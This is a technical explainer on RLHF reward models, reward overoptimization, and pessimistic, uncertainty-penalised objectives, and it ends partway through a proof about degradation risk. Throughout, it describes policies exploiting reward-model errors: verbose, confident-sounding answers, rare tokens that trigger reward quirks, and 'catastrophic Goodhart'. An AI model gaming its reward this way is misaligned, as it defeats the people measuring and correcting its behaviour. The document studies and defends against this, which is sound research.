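# Penalising uncertainty in reward-model-guided fine-tuning, and risk aversion as a safety tool for language models

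## How a reward model steers fine-tuning, and three things called risk aversion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and collects human judgements about which of two answers is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to score well on the predictions. The predictions contain errors, and if the training pushes hard enough towards high scores, the language model will learn to give answers that score well because of those errors. One family of remedies adds some form of caution, often called "risk aversion", a name that covers several different things.

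RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers can be checked. RLHF covers style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert calls its reward "at best a proxy objective".

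### From comparisons to a trained policy

Later experiments took OpenAI's InstructGPT as their template. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt in a further set. The team split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine responses, and trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on them.

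The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are responses and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

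In the last step, the language model becomes a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, does this in small steps and uses a separate network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) name PPO and GRPO as the usual choices in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

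With either algorithm developers usually add a cost for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which fine-tuning started. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

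This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute the formula back in. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt, and that is largest when the two coincide. So ideal training reweights what the reference policy could already produce. A lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by about 148 when β is 0.02.

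That exponential is where a small error in the reward can become a large error in behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates it with three possible responses, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third, the worst, only 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some spurious feature. Suppose the third response has that feature in full and the others lack it. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula gives:

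| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | about 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimization helps because the reward correctly ranks the two common responses. Stronger optimization puts most of the probability on an initially rare response that the reward overrates.

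### Best-of-N, selection without training

A developer can apply the same pressure without changing the model. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers conventionally calculate the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the reference policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives about 5.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

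Best-of-N is convenient for research because it has no training process that could fail to converge, but the compute it needs rises steeply as optimization increases. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours to generate and score. This reached a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, while some of their PPO runs went past 150. The two figures are not comparable as amounts of optimization, because reinforcement learning can increase KL divergence a lot through changes that hardly affect the reward.

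### Overoptimization and the gold reward

Overoptimization means training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. Measuring it requires many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

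The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants (not the β above). Under the best-of-N formula the peak comes at d = a/2b, and anything beyond that is wasted or worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores.

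In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings, but it is consistent with the objective, which applies the same β to moves towards well-understood and poorly understood responses.

As its designers acknowledge, the gold design measures only the error between the proxy and the gold model, which is a model of human labellers whose choices may miss what people actually want. Still, the same curve has appeared in quite different set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows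 a policy trained against written grading criteria on medical questions. The policy's gold score on questions from outside the training distribution peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score continued rising to 72%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists mundane examples of the failure, including verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful and repeated rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk of the reward model.

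### Why high scores contain overestimates

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus random error, and a developer picks the response with the highest score. A response can reach the top by being good or by having a lucky error, and the winner has usually had some of each. Gao and colleagues give the formula for independent, normally distributed errors. The expected true advantage is the apparent advantage multiplied by

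Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. This bias comes from choosing responses for their high scores, and it can arise even when nobody has gamed the reward model and its scores are right on average over all responses.

This alone does not make true quality fall, because under that formula a higher score always means a higher expected reward, only by less than it appears. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be larger, or more often too generous, on the kinds of answers that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. They attribute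 most of the decline to failures of this sort, outside the range of the training data.

A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because the error leaves their ranking unchanged. The example comes from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), and it shows that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that too much training with a flawed scoring system will eventually make quality drop. A cautious method therefore needs to find error that differs between responses.

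### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward can be uncertain because the reward model was trained on too little relevant data. For example, few of the training comparisons may have involved medical dosing or answers of three thousand words. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured what the extra data buys. They repeated the gold-reward design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-N could reach kept improving, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost equally well (0.990 of the variance explained against 0.992), so the exact shape is less certain than the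 slowness. Their theory, which treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, gives a ceiling on the gain:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further does not raise the ceiling. How far a policy can usefully move therefore depends on how many comparisons its reward model was trained on. The experiments tested this with best-of-N and with direct reweighting of sampled responses by exp(r/β), not with PPO or GRPO.

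The other kind of uncertainty is variation that more data would not remove. A policy gives answers of varying quality to the same prompt, and people disagree about which answers are better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Coste and colleagues put the usual range at 60 to 75%. A thousand more judgements on a contested pair of answers would give a more precise estimate of how people split, but they would still disagree.

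The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because an ordinary reward model outputs a single number. Two responses may get equal scores because people are known to be evenly divided over them, or because the training data contained nothing like either. Human disagreement also slows learning about the average preference, but does not prevent it. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels, and the best gold score still rose with more comparisons. A method that lowers rewards to avoid overestimates should respond to reducible uncertainty. If it responds to human disagreement instead, it will steer the policy away from contested topics even where the reward model is accurate.

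### Three meanings of "risk-averse"

**Caution about errors in the reward model.** Hahami and colleagues use "pessimism" to mean replacing an uncertain reward with a lower value before optimizing. Uncertainty is often estimated with an ensemble of several reward models, whose disagreement shows where training data was sparse. A diner is cautious in the same way when she chooses a restaurant with 4.6 stars from two thousand reviews over one with a perfect rating from three.

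**Caution about rare bad outputs.** Here the developer trusts the reward but worries about how outcomes are spread. The developer replaces the average reward with an objective that gives bad results more weight, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A bus company with years of accurate records might choose a route that averages 32 minutes instead of one that averages 30, because the faster route takes 90 minutes one day in fifty.

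Risk aversion can mean that **the trained model itself avoids gambles**, choosing a safe gain over a bet with a higher average return, as an employee might take a fixed salary over a commission that would pay more on average. In one version, the model does this because it values each additional unit of resources less than the last.

Each of these can be present without the others. A policy might give a harmful answer once in a thousand times, with a reward model that has ample data and scores that answer correctly. Pessimism does not lower the score, because there is no uncertainty to penalise, and the policy still has the highest average score if the other 999 answers are good enough. Training on the worst fraction of outcomes can penalise that answer but miss a response whose high score is uncertain. The third response in the table above has the highest score of the three, so it never counts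 among the worst outcomes and the training does not penalise it.

A developer's caution also doesn't determine whether the model itself will take gambles. If labellers consistently prefer bold investment advice, the reward for boldness is well supported by data and the advice scores well every time, so a developer who is cautious in both of the first two senses can still produce a model that gambles. A model can also learn to avoid gambles by accident. If a reward model mistakenly overrated timid choices, hard enough optimization would produce a model that avoids gambles because of exactly the kind of error that pessimism is meant to catch.

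## Why an uncertain reward should be marked down, in theory

The KL penalty is the usual defence against a flawed reward model, but it applies the same penalty for doubling a response's probability whether the reward model's training data contained thousands of similar answers or none. How much this matters depends on how large the reward model's errors can get and which responses they affect.

### What a KL penalty can miss

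In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward U into the true utility V and an error X, so that U = V + X, and asked when a KL penalty still leads to high V. This depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−at), as it does for financial returns. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

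Suppose that rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. Then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Kwa and colleagues construct one by picking a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. Each of those responses is worth at least t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL cost is about

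(c/t) · log(1 / P(reward > t))

and with a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 15 at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require at least 112 nats.

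When the true utility is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. Almost all of the gain in reward is therefore error, and the answers are no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can also happen when a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility and is independent of it, raising the threshold brings average utility back to where it began.

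This proof shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together during ordinary training. Capping the reward also rules out the problem, but it distorts the reward when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards isn't rewarded for increasing its largest gains or reducing its largest losses.

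The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, too. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random token strings were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

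A KL penalty can work well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), where the reward U is the sum of quality V and error X. This equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on V, so lowering β keeps raising V.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. In their counterexample, utility V is standard normal. The reward model makes no error on responses whose utility is beyond ±1, and its error on the mediocre responses in between is normal with variance 4. The reward is right on average at every level of quality, but a very high score is far more likely to come from a large positive error on a mediocre response than from an excellent response. Kwa and colleagues state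 that average utility among the top scorers tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Working through the example gives a limit of 1 instead, the upper edge of the mediocre band. Their point still holds, because a perfect reward would have raised average utility without limit. A penalty that depended on how uncertain each response's reward is could separate the two groups.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

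To build such a penalty, Hahami and colleagues replace the single score for a response with a distribution p(r | x, y) over what its reward might be. In practice, this could be the scores from an ensemble. Training still needs one number per response, so they must reduce the distribution to an "effective reward".

Imagine an adversary who may swap p for some other distribution Q in order to make the average reward look as bad as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

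r_pess = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The solution takes four steps.

1. Set the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, with a constant c to keep the probabilities summing to one: r + β(log Q(r) + 1) − β log p(r) − c = 0.
2. Solve for Q. The adversary's choice is Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / E_p[exp(−r/β)], which is the original distribution tilted towards low rewards.
3. Work out what the tilt costs: KL(Q* ‖ p) = −E_Q*[r]/β − log E_p[exp(−r/β)].
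4. Substitute this into the objective. The two terms in E_Q*[r] cancel, which leaves

r_pess = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This value is never above the mean of p, and it equals the mean only when there is no uncertainty.

Coste and colleagues had already proposed three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_K of an ensemble, without deriving them from a common principle:

- mean: (R₁ + … + R_K)/K
- worst-case optimization (WCO): min(R₁, …, R_K)
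- uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): mean − λ · variance, where the developer chooses λ

All three come out of the formula. When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford any tilt, and the effective reward is the mean. When β approaches zero, tilting is free, and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives WCO. For values in between, the formula expands into

r_pess = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

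where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of skew that is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution everything after the variance vanishes. UWO is therefore the exact answer for Gaussian uncertainty, with λ = 1/(2β).

That value of λ depends on setting two parameters equal, the β that sets how far the policy may move from the reference policy and the β that sets how far the adversary may move from p. Hahami and colleagues do this for convenience and say that the two need not be equal, so a developer can still choose the level of pessimism separately.

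### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores two responses. Eight models give response A a score of 4 and two give it −1. All ten give response B 2.5. A has the higher mean, 3.0, but a variance of 4. B's effective reward is 2.5 for any β, because the models agree.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | A, exact formula | A, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 2.78 | 2.80 |
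| 1 | 97% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −0.60 | −5.00 |

A still scores higher than B at β = 10. As β falls, the exact formula switches to B at about 4.8, and the Gaussian formula at 4. Whether two models out of ten should outweigh the other eight when they disagree depends on how much the developer fears being wrong, and the developer sets β to reflect that.

The Gaussian formula can make the penalty too small or too large. At β = 1 the penalty is too small, because the formula treats A's scores as symmetric when the two dissenting scores are far below the rest. At β = 0.25 the formula gives −5, although the lowest of the ten scores is −1 and no weighted average of them could be lower. At β = 0.1, a value used for the policy in an earlier example, it gives −17. A policy trained on such numbers would avoid an answer on which the models mildly disagree more strongly than an answer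 that all ten models score as terrible.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula as a default, because small ensembles give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of 71% for five models. They also calculate it by dividing by K − 1, which gives 4.44 for A and moves the Gaussian value at β = 1 from 1.00 to 0.78. The formula can only penalise uncertainty that appears in p. If all ten models share a mistake, they will agree and the penalty will be zero. The method therefore depends on ensembles being calibrated, meaning that their disagreement tracks their error.

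### Probability theory alone doesn't require pessimism

The same paper contains a second derivation that ends with the opposite sign. It treats choosing a response as a problem of inference. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible value is zero, and say that a response with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, average over it, which gives E_p[exp(r/β)]. Then apply Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. The resulting policy is the one that ordinary RLHF would produce from the effective reward

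r_opt = +β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

This is never below the mean, and for a Gaussian distribution it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty now raises the reward. At β = 1, response A gets 3.78, well above B.

Used alone, each reward model in the ensemble would multiply a response's probability by exp(Rᵢ/β), before rescaling. The three rules average these multipliers differently. The optimistic formula takes their arithmetic mean, so a high reward from one model can be enough to favour a response. The pessimistic formula takes their harmonic mean, which a few small values pull down. Scoring by the ensemble mean takes their geometric mean, which lies between the other two. At β = 1, the arithmetic, harmonic and geometric means for A are 43.8, 1.8 and 20.1, while all three are 12.2 for B.

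The ensemble mean also has a claim to be the neutral choice. If a developer wants the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty, and believes p, then only the mean of p enters the calculation and the spread is irrelevant. A penalty for uncertainty therefore needs a reason from outside the probabilities. The usual reason is that p is itself an estimate, and optimization will favour the responses for which it is too high. (Optimism has its own use in deciding which responses to collect new judgements on, because a promising but uncertain answer is worth testing.)

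### Guarantees from fixed data

Theorists have worked out what pessimism achieves in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed dataset. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimizes against it is in a similar position. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) trace the difficulty of this setting to what they call spurious correlation. The learned policy and the estimation errors come from the same data, so the policy tends to pick actions whose value happens to be overestimated.

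Suppose a dataset contains one action with a true value of 0.5 that appears 10,000 times, and a hundred actions with a true value of 0 that appear once each. Every observation has normal noise with variance 1. The good action's average will be very close to 0.5, but the highest average among the other hundred will be about 2.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose a worthless one.

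The agent can instead subtract a margin from each average, wide enough that all the true values probably lie within their margins. Here 3.5 standard errors is enough for 95% confidence, which gives a margin of 3.5 for an action seen once and 0.035 for the good action. The lucky action drops to about −1 and the good one to about 0.465, so the agent chooses correctly.

The general proof is short. Write â for the action chosen, a* for the best action and Γ for the margin. When the margins hold,

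value(â) ≥ estimate(â) − Γ(â) ≥ estimate(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ value(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because â had the highest marked-down estimate. So the loss is at most twice the margin of the best action, or 0.07 in the example. This bound does not depend on how well the data cover the other actions. Jin and colleagues extend it to tasks with many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take.

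The data only need to cover the best policy's path. If they cover it well enough, the loss falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the data hardly cover the best policy, pessimism gives no useful guarantee of performing nearly as well as that policy.

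The worst-case criterion matters because a Bayesian could choose differently. If she believed in advance that true values were normally distributed around zero with variance 1, she would halve the lucky action's estimate from 2.5 to 1.25 and still choose it over the action worth 0.5. If her belief were right, that would be the better bet. The pessimistic rule needs no such belief, but it will pass over a barely tested action that really is excellent.

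Jin and colleagues assume that the agent observes rewards directly, whereas RLHF has to infer them from comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse rewards inferred from comparisons, using a simplified reward model. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, the second assumption means freezing the network and training only its last layer.

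The method first fits the weights in the ordinary way. It then draws an ellipsoid of other weights that are statistically compatible with the comparisons, and values each policy using the least favourable weights in it. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the compared responses hardly differed. For example, if no pair in the data differed much in technical detail, the weight on technical detail is uncertain, and a policy that relies on it gets a low value.

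Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first feature, so a naive penalty could be very large for both, even though that weight cannot affect which is better. They fix this by measuring every response's features relative to a common reference point, such as the most typical response in the data.

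With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring a small regularization term, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × (how poorly the data cover the best policy's features)

where n is the number of comparisons. No method can improve on the rate in the worst case. Ordinary fitting without pessimism can do much worse: Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which it loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the loss of the pessimistic method shrinks like 1/√n.

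The constant can be large because it grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. If rewards can lie between −5 and 5, it contributes a factor of about 150. As its designers acknowledge, the method may not be directly usable when the whole reward model is a neural network, because there is no simple ellipsoid to search.

A similar guarantee exists for choosing among finished answers. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose a pessimistic best-of-N, which returns the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward instead of the highest estimate. Their reward is again linear in known features, but they also estimate how reliable each labeller is. With n comparisons, the expected loss falls like 1/√n. To show that the estimates converge, they assume that the comparisons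 vary in every direction of the feature space, a stronger condition than covering the best policy. Data with gaps, where pessimism would be most useful, may not meet that condition.

### Making rare responses cost more

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT may already act as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak for this, and cite Zhu and colleagues' results as part of the evidence.

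They measure coverage by the coefficient

C(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

which is the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of the responses it produces. The reference policy has C = 1. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy would give 2% of the time has C = 50. If the comparisons are between responses drawn from the reference policy, a high C means that the policy relies on responses that few comparisons involve.

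Without pessimism, the number of comparisons a method needs typically depends on the worst-covered policy it could choose. A pessimistic method's requirement can depend instead on C for whichever policy one wants to match, which theorists call single-policy concentrability. The learned policy then does at least nearly as well as every well-covered policy. These include the starting model, which is the reference policy and so is perfectly covered, so the learned policy is never much worse than the starting model.

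KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, and the logarithm grows slowly. If the policy moves all its probability onto a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, while the chi-squared divergence, usually defined as C − 1, is 999,999. Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They build it into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of the probability ratio as the reward. Their version, χPO, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, a one-line code change.

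With β = 0.02 and only the KL penalty, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds under the ideal policy by about 148. The combined penalty reduces this factor to 4.5, if the probability of the other response stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues left open whether some other penalty could cope with heavy-tailed errors. For the chi-squared divergence, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives a partial answer:

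rise in average error ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × variance of the error under the reference policy)

If the variance is finite, a small chi-squared divergence can raise the error only slightly, however extreme the rarest errors are. In the earlier example, where rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, the variance is 0.75. Raising the average reward by 15 then requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whereas a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats was enough. This protection is lost when the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite.

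This penalty doesn't require an ensemble or any other explicit estimate of uncertainty, and Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for it without requiring the reward to be linear. It uses rarity under the reference policy as a proxy for uncertainty, which works when the comparisons come from that policy. But a reward model trained on answers from elsewhere may be reliable on responses the reference policy seldom gives, and the penalty will still hold the policy back from them. A trust region weighted by the covariance of the reward estimates would instead restrict movement only in uncertain directions.

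The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Real preferences can be circular, with people favouring A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. For preferences in general, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. Their self-play version, in which the policy competes against itself, needs data that cover more than the policy to be matched, but still far less than every policy it might have chosen.

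## The chance of ending up worse than the starting model, in theory and simulation

A developer who fine-tunes a language model already has a working model and could keep it. Besides asking how good the result might be, she can ask how likely the training is to make the model worse. Reinforcement learning researchers were studying that question, under the name "safe policy improvement", before RLHF existed.

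### Improving a policy without making it worse

Policy iteration is a classic way to train an agent that takes many actions in sequence. It estimates how good each action is in each state, assuming the agent follows its current policy afterwards, then switches to a policy that always takes the highest-rated action. If the estimates are exact, the agent never gets worse. If they can be wrong by up to ε, one switch can make the policy worse by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. When γ = 0.99, this is 198 times ε.

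Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed moving only part of the way. Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the current policy π with the proposed policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α) · π + α · π′

They prove that the improvement is at least

(α/(1 − γ)) · (A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)))

Here A is the average advantage of the proposed actions in the states that the current policy visits, and ε is now the largest such advantage or disadvantage in any single state. As α shrinks, the second term shrinks faster than the first, so if A is positive, a small enough step is sure to improve the policy. With rewards between 0 and R, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. For example, if R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, mixing in 0.25% of the new policy guarantees a gain of at least 0.00125.

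Short steps help here because the estimates describe the current policy. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, they predict a new policy's performance well when the two policies lead to similar distributions of states. Even with short steps, *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes, large enough errors in the values can stop conservative policy iteration from improving the policy at all. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of the method yet kept its step-by-step guarantee when a function approximator, such as a neural network, supplied the values.

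Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, wanted a guarantee that people could use. The user chooses a baseline and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the baseline with probability at most δ. It works from recorded data:

1. Set aside a fifth of the recorded trajectories and use them to search for one promising policy.
2. Estimate that policy's performance on the remaining trajectories, giving more weight to those it would have been more likely to produce.
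3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the performance.
4. Return the policy if the bound reaches the baseline, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because an algorithm that tested many policies on the same data would eventually pass a bad one by luck. The choice of bound also matters. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute a 95% bound on simulated data with a long upper tail. One that makes no extra assumptions was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was much more cautious than the user had asked for. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data, was wrong about 5% of the time, but it doesn't come with a strict guarantee. They also found that conservative policy iteration, tested on a small grid world, needed more trajectories than their plots covered to make a single change.

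A developer who repeats the procedure takes the risk again each time. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound on the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 5%, that chance could reach 50% over ten rounds.

Step 2 is the obstacle in RLHF because it requires recorded trajectories with their true rewards, and the developer has only the reward model's scores. If she tests the new policy using those scores, a policy that exploits the reward model's errors will pass.

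### Degradation risk

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a paper they revised in 2026, keep the aim of not ending up worse and put the error in the reward itself. They treat the reward model's scores R as the true rewards r* plus normally distributed errors:

R ~ N(r*, Σ)

The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance of the error on each response and how the errors on different responses vary together. The errors are assumed to average zero, so this error model excludes any fault that every retrained reward model would share, such as a bias towards long answers.

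Degradation risk is the probability that the fine-tuned policy is no better than the reference policy under the true reward:

P(π(R) · r* ≤ π_ref · r*)

where π · r* means the average true reward of policy π. The randomness comes from the reward model. Imagine a developer who trains it a thousand times on fresh data, fine-tunes a policy against each version, and counts the policies that failed to improve. The measure ignores the size of a loss, so a drop of 0.001 counts as much as a collapse. It also counts a tie as a failure, which means that leaving the model alone has a degradation risk of 100%.

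Banerjee and colleagues then ask which trust region makes this probability smallest. For a single prompt, the regions they compare mostly have the form

½ · Σ_y h(y) · (π(y) − π_ref(y))² ≤ radius

where h(y) is the price of changing the probability of response y. Setting h = 1 gives an ordinary Euclidean distance. Setting h(y) = 1/π_ref(y) approximates the KL divergence for small steps. With h(y) = σ²(y), the variance of the error, the policy pays more to move where the reward is uncertain. The general version replaces h with a matrix, which can also take account of correlated errors.

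They prove that Σ itself is the best such matrix. The result holds for any true reward that distinguishes between responses, as long as the steps are small enough that no response's probability can reach zero.

### Why the direction matters and the radius does not

The proof is easiest to follow for one prompt and independent errors.

1. Within the trust region, the best move against the scores is d(y) = s · (R(y) − c)/h(y). The constant c makes the changes sum to zero, and the radius determines the step length s.
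2. The true gain from this move is the sum of d(y) · r*(y). Rearranging gives s times the sum of R(y) · v(y), where v(y) = (r*(y) − c*)/h(y) is the direction the same rule would take with a perfect reward model.
3. Since v contains no noise, that sum is normally distributed. Its mean is the sum of r*(y) · v(y), and its variance is the sum of σ²(y) · v(y)².
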